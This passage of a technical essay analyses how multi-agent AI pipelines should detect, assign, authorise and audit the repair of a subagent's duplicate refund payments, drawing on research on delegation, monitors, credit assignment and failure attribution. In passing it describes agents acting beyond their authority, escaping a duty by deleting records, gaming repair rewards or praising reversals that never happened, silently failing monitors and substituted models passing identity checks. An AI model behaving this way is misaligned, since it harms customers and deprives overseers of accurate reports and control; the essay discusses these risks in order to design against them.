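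### Giving permission for one repair

The failed subagent could send payments but not reverse them. Giving every subagent permission to reverse payments would fix that, but an attacker who controlled one could then take money from all 200 customers. The inheriting agent needs permission to make only this repair.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", which the system checks each time an agent tries to act. The contents of an ordinary access token, by contrast, are fixed once a server issues it. The paper also requires permissions to narrow along a delegation chain, so that no agent can pass on more than it has.

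Under this last rule, the orchestrator can't authorise a backup to reverse payments because it can't reverse them itself. The company has to grant that permission from outside the chain, and it can do so in advance by letting the takeover program issue the permission when a case is open. *Agent libOS* likewise treats a compensation as a separate operation with its own authorisation, so permission to pay a customer doesn't include permission to take the money back.

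When the case opens, the monitor has found only one duplicate, so nobody can yet list the payments to reverse. The program can therefore grant permission in two stages. It first lets the backup read the payment log and the list of amounts owed. Once the backup has found the duplicates and ordinary code has confirmed them, the program lets the backup reverse those 40 payments, once each, within half an hour. The grant ends early if the case closes.

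Nobody seems to have measured how well this works. *Always-On Agents* found no study that scored systems on undoing the effects of tools after the original authority has lapsed, which is what a backup has to do here.

### When the monitor fails

The procedure can't start if the monitor has failed, and a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. *Adopting trust and assurance as indicators for the reassignment of responsibilities* (Gâteau, Ouedraogo and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for moving a monitoring agent's duties to another agent. An agent passes the method's test for a duty only if it meets three conditions.

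1. It has all the access rights that the duty requires.
2. It has all the capabilities that the duty requires.
3. Its trust level, which reflects how well it has carried out past tasks, is at or above a set minimum.

An agent scores 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When an agent scores 0, the system picks another agent that scores 1, choosing the one with the highest trust level.

Gâteau and colleagues illustrate this with a network that watches weather stations and the power grid and sends alerts to the public. When the mobile network goes down, the agent that sends text messages can no longer reach the agent that gives it instructions. The text-message agent scores 1 on three of its four duties, but 0 on the duty to react immediately. The system revokes its access rights, isolates it, and gives its responsibilities to the agent that sends emails, which then requests the rights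 it needs.

This works for failures that show up in an agent's rights or connections. A language-model monitor could keep all its rights and connections and still overlook duplicate payments. Its trust level would fall only after somebody else noticed the failure. A developer could look for such failures by regularly adding a fake duplicate to a copy of the payment log and checking whether the monitor reports it. If it doesn't, another agent takes over the monitoring. That agent should not be the backup, because the backup would then have to verify its own repair.

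Gâteau and colleagues considered only one faulty agent at a time. If the monitor and its replacement run on the same model, both may miss the same duplicates. A few lines of ordinary code that compare total payments with the total owed would be a useful second check because they don't depend on a model.

### The double refunds, minute by minute

Suppose each of the 40 customers was owed £25, so the subagent paid out £2,000 instead of £1,000. One of the other subagents still has eight customers to pay. The company has named two backups and, after them, a person in its accounts team.

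| Time | What happens | Excess not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The subagent ends its session after sending 80 payments and 40 confirmation emails | £1,000 |
| 11:00 | The monitor finds one customer with two payments. The takeover program pauses the batch | £1,000 |
| 11:01 | The program sends the first backup the company's rule, the amounts owed and the payment log, and sets a deadline of 11:04 | £1,000 |
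| 11:04 | The first backup hasn't replied. The program cancels its access and names the second | £1,000 |
| 11:05 | The second backup restates the duty correctly | £1,000 |
| 11:08 | The second backup finds all 40 duplicates, and ordinary code confirms them | £1,000 |
| 11:15 | The person in accounts approves the list of reversals and the wording of a correction email. The orchestrator has a subagent send the emails | £1,000 |
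| 11:20 | The second backup receives permission for the 40 reversals and starts | £1,000 |
| 11:25 | It has reversed 37 payments. The other three reversals failed because the customers had spent the money | £75 |
| 11:30 | The monitor confirms that 37 customers have one refund, three have two, and nobody has none | £75 |
| 11:35 | The person in accounts accepts the three remaining cases, and the program closes its own | £75 |

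Between 11:20 and 11:25, the connection could have dropped during the 26th reversal, leaving the backup unable to tell whether the reversal had worked. The backup could then have safely resent the request with the same identifier. The first backup could also have resumed and tried to start the repair, but the program had already cancelled its access. Even if it hadn't, the payment service would have refused a second reversal for the same refund.

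The first emails remain in the customers' inboxes. The correction has to say that the company paid £25 twice by mistake, that it will take back one payment, and that the customer keeps the other. It should say "will take back" because the reversal hasn't happened yet and may fail. The three customers who have spent the money need another message, and the person in accounts should decide what to ask of them.

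Waiting for approval took seven minutes, during which more customers could have spent the money. The company could save most of that time by approving in advance a standard correction email and reversals up to a fixed total.

Eight customers are still waiting for their first refund. Nobody knows yet why the subagent paid twice, so the program shouldn't simply lift the pause. It can resume the payments safely if each one carries an identifier derived from the refund owed, because the payment service will then reject a second payment for the same refund. If the original 200 refunds had carried such identifiers, the service would have rejected the 40 duplicates.

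## Can agents be trained to take up a repair that falls to them?

The takeover program can name a backup and give it permission to reverse 40 payments. But the backup is a language model and may still do the job badly or not at all, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in more than a third of Wu and colleagues' takeover tasks. Training might help. However, developers also train agents, usually rightly, to stay within their assigned tasks, and a repair often falls outside those tasks.

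### Ignoring a harm and acting without authority

Suppose the subagent that still has eight customers to pay finds the log of 80 payments to 40 customers. It could pay its own eight and say nothing, so the harm continues. Or it could charge the 40 customers' cards without authorisation.

Acting without authority can cost more than not acting. Suppose recovering a duplicate refund is worth £25 to the company, while taking back a correct one does £60 of damage (the £25 plus a £35 overdraft fee). If p is the probability that a payment is a duplicate, reversing it makes sense only when 25p > 60(1 − p), so the agent should be at least 71% sure. The log alone may not justify that confidence, because some customers may be owed two refunds. Reporting the payments costs very little, so it is the better choice if someone will read the report in time.

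*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies a similar conflict in a simulated rescue. A user sends a vehicle to fetch John, and on the way it finds Sheila. One version of the vehicle's program scores 100 points for each person rescued, 50 for each person on board and −100 for each death, minus time and exposure to hazards. The vehicle detours if its score just after the extra pickup would be higher than its current score. If fetching Sheila takes five units of time on safe ground, the detour adds 45 points, so the vehicle goes. John's deadline may then pass before the vehicle reaches him, but the calculation ends at Sheila's pickup and leaves out the 100 points it would lose if he died.

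Forbidding hazardous routes doesn't save John either. A version called "dutiful" makes a detour only if it can still reach John in time. It leaves Sheila, fetches John, and then picks up a third victim, Max. In the experiments, it completed most of its assigned rescues and still made some extra ones.

The subagent could apply the same test, helping with the duplicates only if its eight customers would still get their money on time. But every vehicle in the simulation is allowed to pick up anyone it finds, so the test only covers whether an agent has time to help, not whether it has the authority to. The researchers also wrote these rules by hand, so the results don't show that an agent can learn them.

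### What OpenAI's specification asks of an agent

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution, from which Shen and colleagues took their ethics rubric. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has explicit rules for agents, and several of these rules affect repairs. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so.

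| Rule | What it means for the double refunds |
|---|---|
| Stay within the agreed scope, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest | A subagent whose scope covers only payments may not reclaim any |
| Ask for approval if a wider scope would substantially improve the result | It may report the duplicates and offer to reverse them |
| Don't act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing | It may not write to a regulator on its own initiative |
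| Keep all sub-agents within the same scope, and make sure they obey stop orders | The orchestrator has to pass on a pause |
| Before an irreversible action, try to limit the damage if the plan fails, for example by documenting how to reverse it | The subagent should leave a usable record before it sends the emails |
| Treat tool outputs as information, with no authority by default | A monitor's alert that arrives as a tool output doesn't authorise a repair |

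An agent that follows these rules is unlikely to take money from customers without permission, but it may still ignore the duplicates if it doesn't connect them with its own task. A developer can avoid much of the conflict by making the repair part of an agent's scope from the start. OpenAI suggests recording a scope in fields such as the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. For the backup, these could be the reversal tool, 11:50 and £1,000. Training then has the simpler task of teaching the agent to carry out repairs that are in scope and report those that aren't.

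According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an October 2025 revision of its specification clarified that a model may sometimes treat a tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Taking money from 40 customers is a serious side effect, so the developer should state explicitly that the backup must act on cases the takeover program opens. OpenAI's summaries of later revisions, including one in August 2026, list no change to the rules on scope or delegation.

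These rules make a delegating agent responsible for keeping its subagents in scope, but they don't determine which agent must repair the damage from a subagent's mistake within that scope. An OpenAI developer guide makes the root agent, its term for the orchestrator, responsible for combining the subagents' responses and giving the final one. That responsibility covers the answer, but an answer can be accurate while 40 customers still have too much money. The subagents in that system also share the same tools, so several of them might be able to make the same repair.

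The specification also tells a model to do nothing when two of its highest-level principles conflict, which would leave the duplicates in place.

### Why a shared reward teaches so little

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training makes actions more likely if they led to above-average rewards and less likely if they led to below-average ones. When several agents produce one result, the training program also has to determine how much each contributed, which researchers call credit assignment.

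The simplest method gives every agent the team's reward. Suppose that reward is how many of 200 customers end up with exactly one refund. The team usually scores 199 because one duplicate goes unrepaired. In one run, the backup reverses the duplicate, but a subagent elsewhere misses three payments, so the team scores 197. That is below average, so training makes the backup slightly less likely to repair a duplicate. Over many runs, the effects of other agents' mistakes average out, but the backup learns slowly, and an agent that does nothing receives the same reward as the one that makes the repair.

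A difference reward compares the outcome with what would have happened without the agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Here G is the team's outcome and G₋ᵢ is the outcome had agent i done nothing. The team scored 197 and would have scored 196 without the repair, so the backup's difference reward is 1. The three missed payments lower both scores equally, so they don't affect the reward. If the orchestrator could have reversed the duplicate but didn't, the team would still have scored 197 without the orchestrator, so the orchestrator's reward for the repair is zero.

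### When either agent could have made the repair

The difference reward stops working when the agents can replace each other. In the table's example, there is one duplicate refund, which either the backup or the orchestrator can reverse. The outcome is 1 if the customer ends up with exactly one refund and 0 otherwise.

| What happens | Outcome | Backup's difference reward | Orchestrator's difference reward |
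|---|---|---|---|
| The backup reverses it, and nobody else would have | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The backup reverses it, but the orchestrator would otherwise have done so | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both try, and the payment service refuses the second attempt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both try, and the service accepts both attempts | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Neither tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly penalises a double reversal. But when the orchestrator would have stepped in, the backup can get nothing for a repair it made. It gets 1 if the training program works out what would have happened by replaying the orchestrator's recorded actions, and 0 if the program lets the orchestrator respond to the backup's absence.

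Difference rewards can teach both agents to neglect the repair. Suppose they choose at the same time, the service accepts only one reversal, and one agent tries with probability p. The other agent's expected difference reward for trying is then 1 − p. If the computing needed to try reduces that reward by 0.2, trying is worthwhile only while p is below 80%. As in the two-agent volunteer's dilemma, training could settle on each agent trying 80% of the time, which leaves 4% of duplicates unrepaired, or on one agent always trying and the other never trying.

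Another method, the Shapley value, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. If either of two agents would have made the repair alone, each gets half the credit, even if one of them stood by. The method also requires the outcome for every subset of the team, so the amount of computation grows quickly, from 4 outcomes for two agents to 512 for a manager and eight coders.

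Counting the delay that the backup prevented gives a better training signal. If the orchestrator would have acted ten minutes later, and three more customers would have spent £25 each by then, the backup's repair saved £75, even though the orchestrator would eventually have made it. The simplest solution, though, is to train the backup on cases where no other agent can make the repair, so the outcome clearly depends on the backup.

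### Results with language models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested a reward of this kind on pairs of small language models that solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, the researchers also have the Solver answer without that reasoning. If the Solver does just as well alone, the Thinker gets zero reward. They can't remove the Solver because there would be no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the results of the two attempts.

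The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training on two of their five test sets.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual reward | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

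The gains on MATH500 are small but consistent, while the results on AMC23 vary widely. With a different training algorithm, the counterfactual reward lowered another model's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4. The reward also requires extra evaluations, so the methods compared did not use equal amounts of compute. Li and colleagues conclude that such rewards are often useful but not always better.

The two agents also graded themselves and each other. These grades adjusted the reward only slightly, so a wrong answer still earned a negative reward however highly the agents rated their work. A similar limit would be important for repairs, because otherwise two agents could earn a reward by praising a reversal that never happened.

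A repair can depend on a single message, such as the monitor's alert, so it would help to give each message its own credit during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists only one method, C3, that does this by counterfactual comparison. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains that C3 runs the alternatives from the point where an agent wrote the message. Earlier researchers usually had to estimate what would have happened, because a robot can't easily return the physical world to an earlier state. A conversation between language models is easier to restart, but a real payment can't be replayed, so training repairs that involve payments this way would require a simulated payment service. The survey adds that the method needs more computation as the run gets longer and the number of messages grows.

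### Training for what comes after a violation

These rewards measure outcomes and contain no rule about what an agent owes after a failure. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) brings contrary-to-duty obligations into reinforcement learning. In its example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind, and each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time. The drone ought to reach a checkpoint, but if the wind pushes it north towards a playground, it ought to return to the start and try again.

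In their logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its best strategy guarantees, given its rewards. To check the second obligation, the researchers force the drone north and test whether its best strategy from there gives at least a 60% chance of returning to the start on the next move. The check applies to a finished strategy, and the drone has to correct only its own deviation.

The paper also describes a way to change a strategy to meet an obligation, but the researchers applied it to avoiding the playground in the first place. They required at least a 75% chance of avoiding it. The method raises that chance while it is below 75% and otherwise raises the expected reward. The expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120 because the safer route is longer.

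In another experiment, the same researchers used a "shield" to block forbidden moves while an agent was learning. The agent never broke the rule during training, but once the shield was removed, its chance of following the rule was below 20% on average. By analogy, in a pipeline with strict permissions, a backup that trains with software blocking every wrong reversal may never learn to recognise one.

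The drone experiment suggests a way to train agents to inherit a repair. A developer could start each training run after the violation, when the duplicates are already in the log and the failed subagent's session has ended, and reward a different agent for making the repair.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) addresses what it calls norm avoidance, where an agent escapes a rule by making it stop applying. Its method tracks whether the agent, rather than an outside event, stopped the rule from applying, and keeps that information for the rest of the run. This matters for a duty that begins when "the records show two payments", because an agent could escape it by deleting one of the payment records. Rewarding each repair creates the opposite incentive, to pay customers twice and then collect the reward for fixing the error. A difference reward avoids this if it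 covers the whole run, since the customers would have been just as well off had the agent done nothing.

### Paying another agent to make the repair

When different companies own the agents, no single developer sets all the rewards, so an agent may have no reason to repair a failure that harms another company's customers. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement learning agents agree to transfer reward to one another under stated conditions.

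Their simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5, a lone defector and its partner get −1.5 each. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

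The game Cleanup is closer to a repair. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, but cleaning earns nothing. With a contract, the other agents pay whoever cleans for each piece of waste removed. Similarly, suppose reversing a duplicate is worth 1 to the orchestrator's owner but costs the backup 0.2 and brings it no benefit. Without a contract, the backup does nothing and both get 0. If the orchestrator pays 0.3 for the reversal, it keeps 0.7 and the backup gains 0.1. The contract should still name a single backup.

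Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every stable outcome maximises the agents' total reward if one agent proposes a contract, any agent can veto it, all agents can observe the whole game, and the contract can depend on everything that happens. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point. In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to far more cooperation than separate training in most of the games. In the more complex games, contracts usually matched or exceeded the total reward from training all the agents as one.

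The proof allows all of the gain to go to the agent that proposes the contract, and its result can fail if two agents can propose contracts. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand for each game. Agents in these games can't break a contract, because the contract changes the reward they learn from. A language model that has finished training receives no such reward, so a contract is only more text for it to follow.

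In more recent work, language models write the contracts themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), each agent proposes a contract and the agents then vote on the proposals. The benchmark also lets agents hand over their decisions to mediators whose full plans are public in advance. Every agent can likewise know beforehand whom the takeover program will name. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has agents negotiate the terms and finds that they perform poorly in asymmetric settings. Repairs are usually asymmetric, since one party has suffered the loss and another has the permission to reverse it, so it is safer to agree on the terms before anything goes wrong.

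### What the training cases would have to include

None of these experiments trained one agent to take over a repair from another. To try this, a developer would need cases in which the agent should make the repair and cases in which it should not. If every training case rewarded reversing a payment, the agent would learn to do so whenever it saw two payments.

| Training case | Correct response | Mistake to train away |
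|---|---|---|
| The agent is the named backup and has permission | Reverse the duplicates and report the result | Ignoring the harm |
| It is the named backup but lacks permission | Ask for permission and wait | Charging the customers' cards instead |
| Another agent is already making the repair | Leave the payments alone | Reversing them twice |
| The named agent has missed its deadline | Tell the takeover program | Assuming that somebody else will |
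| No agent has the duty | Report the duplicates to the orchestrator or the company | Staying silent, or acting without authority |
| The customer was owed two refunds | Leave both in place | Taking back a correct payment |

Ordinary code can score most of these cases from the simulated payment records and the messages sent. The developer should also test the agent on kinds of failure left out of training, such as deleted files or wrong bookings. Otherwise a high score might only mean that the agent has learned to handle refunds.

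## How can an auditor tell who failed and who should have acted?

A backup that does well on training cases may still fail to act when a real duplicate appears, so an auditor has to check what happened. For the double refunds, the auditor has to establish which agent caused the extra payments, which agent then had to recover the money, and whether it did so in time. Researchers have built benchmarks for finding the cause, but judging the repair depends mostly on what the pipeline recorded while it was running.

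### Finding the agent and the step

Much of the research on failure attribution uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs from failed runs. In each log, experts marked the responsible agent and its decisive step. 58 of the logs come from Magentic-One, a system with hand-designed agents, and these logs average 52 steps. The other 126 come from teams that a program assembled for each task, and average 9 steps.

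As before, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

Here τᵢ is the run as it would have continued if the agent at step i had acted correctly, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*. Liao and colleagues use a language model to judge how the corrected run would have gone, without rerunning anything, and the benchmark's human experts also relied on judgment.

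The first methods had a language model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that seemed to contain the error. The table compares how often these methods, random choice, and EMFA (Liao and colleagues' method) were right when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Hand-designed teams: agent | Hand-designed teams: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
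|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

On the shorter logs, all three early methods found the right step less often than random choice.

EMFA starts from the step where the failure became visible. It identifies which steps used information from earlier ones, traces the faulty information back, and separates the source of the error from the steps that only passed it on. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that isn't working. This gives at most four suspects, and the model then predicts which correction would have prevented the failure. Without tracing the information back, EMFA found the right step in only 1.7% of the logs from hand-designed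 teams.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) reports similar accuracy with a method that is cheaper to run. The method traces handoffs and distinctive numbers or phrases back from the final result, and gives the model details of only the steps they connect. Across all 184 logs, it found the exact step in up to 46.7% and the right agent in up to 69.6%, depending on the model. These tests supplied the correct answer to each task, which usually makes attribution easier. EMFA's results without the correct answers work out to about 45% and 69%, so the two methods are roughly equal in accuracy and at the top of the published results.

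A newer model alone doesn't solve the problem. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each log in one go, it found the right step in only 2 of the 58 logs from hand-designed teams, even though it had the correct answer to the task.

Accuracy is lower still on long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Its best method found the exact step in 24.1% of them and the right agent in 51.1%. Always naming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would have found the right agent in 40.3%. On a smaller set of 200 logs, the best scores with other models were 31.5% for the step and 64.5% for the agent.

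An auditor can therefore use these methods to decide where to look first, but shouldn't treat their output as a verdict.

### When the error appears in another agent's work

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program throws an exception where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently. The effects of an early bad decision may not show until many steps later.

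Zhang and colleagues describe a real case from a team of travel-planning agents. The accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as if they covered two nights, and later agents planned the trip with the wrong figure. One budget check corrected the cost of food and activities but not the lodging total. A reader of the final itinerary would see a budget error, although the mistake began in the search for accommodation. Across the benchmark, the median run continued for 48 steps after the original error.

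The double refunds could have a similar history. Suppose the log contains these six steps.

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Told the subagent to pay 40 customers, and to pay again if the payment service didn't confirm within ten seconds |
| 2 | Subagent | Sent 40 payments, which the service accepted but was slow to confirm |
| 3 | Subagent | Sent 40 more payments |
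| 4 | Subagent | Emailed the customers and reported "40 refunds sent" |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Marked the batch complete |
| 6 | Monitor | Found one customer with two payments |

The error first appears in the subagent's work, at step 3. There would have been no duplicate payments if the subagent had checked the payment records before paying again, or if the orchestrator had told it to check. The orchestrator's step came first, so the orchestrator is responsible under the Who&When definition.

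Zhang and colleagues treat an instruction as the cause of a failure if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out. If the orchestrator had instead written "check the records before paying again" and the subagent had ignored it, the cause would be step 3.

Suppose the other four subagents had the same instruction, but the service confirmed their payments in time. An auditor comparing all five could easily conclude that one subagent was faulty, when it had only been the first to get a slow reply.

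### Why the usual definition misses a failure to repair

Suppose the company counts it as a failure if customers still have two refunds at noon. The orchestrator could then have prevented the failure at step 5 by comparing the payments with the amounts owed and arranging to recover the excess. A backup that ignored the monitor's alert could also have prevented it. But the definition selects the earliest decisive step, which is still the instruction at step 1. It never selects an agent that neglected the repair if an earlier correction would have prevented the failure.

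Benchmarks treat a missed check differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* blames the verifier responsible for it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the missed check may appear in the explanation, but the step that introduced the error remains the cause. If the refund pipeline had a monitor that approved every payment in advance, the same log would have a different correct answer under each benchmark. A company therefore needs to choose its rule before the audit, and an attribution tool's score under one rule may not carry over to the other.

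### Experts disagree about the cause

The task is difficult partly because people also disagree on the right answer. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same log, they chose the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed 60 of the 1,200 logs, some of them because they were ambiguous.

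Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause a failure, without requiring a single culprit. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, while just one expert marked 56.1%. Experts can disagree about how the agents should have done the task. In one example, one analyst expected the team to search the web first, while another thought it could reasonably start by writing code.

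The paper concludes that language models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested, because those benchmarks accept only one answer. That seems partly right, but on long logs, Zhang and colleagues' best method came within five steps of the reference answer 37.4% of the time, while pairs of human annotators came that close to each other 50.3% of the time. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that disagreement among experts doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

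A ranked list of suspects is more useful to an auditor than a single name. To produce such lists, In and colleagues ran several models and counted how many marked each step. Combinations of different models matched the experts' rankings better than repeated runs of any one model. For the refunds, the list might put the orchestrator's instruction first and the subagent's second round of payments next, and the company could then fix both.

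### What the record has to contain

An auditor judging the repair has to know which agent had the duty at each moment and what that agent could have done. The table applies this to the second backup's takeover from the first.

| What the auditor asks | What the pipeline should record | For the double refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigned what? | Each instruction as the recipient received it, with the sender's name | The orchestrator's full instruction, including the line about paying again |
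| Who knew of the failure, and when? | The time at which each alert reached an agent, and what the agent wrote in response | The monitor found a duplicate at 11:00, and the first backup received the case at 11:01 |
| Who could have repaired it? | Every permission, with the times at which it began and ended | The second backup could reverse payments from 11:20 |
| Who accepted the duty? | Each agent's restatement of the duty, or its silence at the deadline | The first backup was silent at 11:04, and the second restated the duty at 11:05 |
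| What did the agents do? | Each request, the payment service's reply, and the final balances | The second backup reversed 37 payments, and three attempts failed |

The auditor can conclude from this record that the first backup missed its deadline and the second took over in time. The second backup knew of all 40 duplicates by 11:08 but could do nothing about them until 11:20, so those 12 minutes shouldn't count against it. The first backup's silence should count against it only if its session was still running, so the pipeline should record when sessions start and end.

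Logs often leave out the instructions and messages each agent received, which make up much of the evidence about who caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from logs that contain only the agents' outputs. In its own tests, step accuracy was 30% with complete logs and 17% without the agents' inputs and a description of the system. The paper's benchmark records every input, output and tool call, along with each agent's prompts and tools. An audit of the repair would also need clock times, acknowledgements and changes in permissions, which the benchmark's list of fields doesn't include.

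Even a complete log can't prove that an agent noticed something. It can show that a list with 80 payments was in the orchestrator's context at 10:00, but the model may have overlooked it. An auditor can look for a remark about the duplicates, or have a language model search the transcripts, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. A simpler rule is to count the deadline from when the alert arrives, whether or not the agent shows any sign of understanding it.

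The record should also show decisions not to act. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes judging an agent over a whole episode, in which it may notice something, wait, ask, act or deliberately hold back. The paper reports no experiments, but the idea is useful for auditing repairs. A backup that leaves a payment alone because the customer was owed two refunds has done its job, but an auditor can't tell it from one that failed to act unless the record gives its reason.

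Ferreira also distinguishes three parties behind an agent. The delegator assigns the task, the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. For the failed subagent, the delegator was the orchestrator and the principal was the company. If an outside vendor ran the software, the vendor was the owner and could have stopped the subagent without any authority over the refunds. An auditor who knows only who assigned the task could miss the party that could have stopped the payments.

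### What a signature proves

If all five subagents use the same account at the payment service, an auditor can see from the service's log that "the refund agent" paid twice, but not which subagent it was. Each agent needs its own identifier, even when several share a model and a role.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity with four layers:

- **Algorithmic.** A fingerprint of the model, computed from its files, with details of where the model came from.
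- **Behavioural.** A record of how the agent normally performs, for comparison with how it performs now.
- **Cryptographic.** An identifier derived from a public key. The agent proves that the identifier belongs to it by signing messages with the matching private key.
- **Delegation.** A signed, time-limited authorisation that ties the agent's actions to a responsible person.

An outside organisation can add signed statements about the agent, for example that it has audited the model. Anyone can check who signed a statement and whether someone has altered it since. In the refund case, the delegation record could show that the company authorised the second backup to reverse 40 payments between 11:20 and 11:50. The backup's signature on each request would make it hard to dispute later which key was used to sign it.

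A valid signature doesn't prove which model was running. Ramil and colleagues explain that some existing systems certify the machine or container on which a program runs, but not the model inside it. Other proposals put a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity document, but the operator could publish the fingerprint of an approved model and then run a different one. The behavioural layer is meant to catch this, because a substitute may perform differently. It would be less useful against a substitute that behaves normally until it handles a refund.

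A signature also doesn't make a statement true. The subagent could have signed "40 refunds sent" with a valid key while running the approved model within its authority. It would have passed every identity check and still paid 40 customers twice. A signed acknowledgement proves that an agent's key was used to accept the duty, but the auditor needs the payment service's records to know whether the money came back.

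### Planting a harmless fault

Real failures are a poor test of a pipeline because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Researchers and companies can avoid this problem by planting faults themselves.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) uses planted faults to test attribution. Its 12,326 failures come from runs that originally succeeded. The researchers replay the beginning of a run exactly, insert an error, and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if the error turns success into failure, so they know the cause without asking experts. The runs average only 7.5 steps, so they don't test the long delays that make attribution hardest.

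*AgenTracer* (2025) trains a model on data produced with planted faults and replays. The model has 8 billion parameters but outperformed much larger general-purpose models on Who&When by up to 18%. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%, which is some evidence that attribution can help agents do better. Luo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their method's answers lead to successful repairs.

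A test of repair has to leave the pipeline running after the fault and record which agent responds. Huang, Jia, Bu and their colleagues came close to such a test by planting faults, but they mainly measured whether the team still reached the right answer. Wu and colleagues' takeover tasks check the repair, but assign it to a single successor. A company could run a drill to test its own refund pipeline.

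1. It creates a test customer whose account it controls, and pays that customer's £25 refund twice.
2. It tells one person in the accounts team about the drill, but none of the agents.
3. It records which agent first reports the duplicate, which one accepts the duty, and which ones try to reverse a payment.
4. At a fixed time, it ends the drill and recovers anything the agents have left.

The company should vary the drill. In some runs, the first backup would not respond, or would lack permission to reverse payments. In others, two agents would have permission, so the company can see whether both try to reverse the same payment. A few test customers should have a valid claim to two refunds, as in the training cases. The test accounts also need to look ordinary, because an agent that recognises a drill may be more careful than usual.

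A few successful drills are weak evidence that a pipeline rarely neglects duplicates. If a pipeline neglects a share p of all duplicates, its chance of passing n independent drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 drills, that chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%, so a pipeline that passes all 30 could still be neglecting nearly one duplicate in ten. Ruling out a neglect rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 successful drills.

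### Measuring the repair

The measures below are proposals, not an established standard. The last column applies them to the double refunds, with time counted from 10:00, when the subagent's session ended.

| Proposed measure | How to calculate it | The double refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to discovery | From the failure to the first alert | 60 minutes |
| Time to acknowledgement | From the first alert until an agent correctly restates the duty | 5 minutes |
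| Time to repair | From the first alert until another agent confirms the result | 30 minutes |
| Share that nobody took up | Failures for which no agent or person accepted the duty, divided by all failures | 0 of 40 |
| Share repaired twice | Failures with more than one completed reversal, divided by all repaired failures | 0 of 37 |
| Share of wrong reversals | Correct payments that agents took back, divided by all payments they took back | 0 of 37 |

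In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a run typically lasts another 48 steps after an error. An agent could have noticed the error at any point or not at all, so this number doesn't measure how long discovery took.

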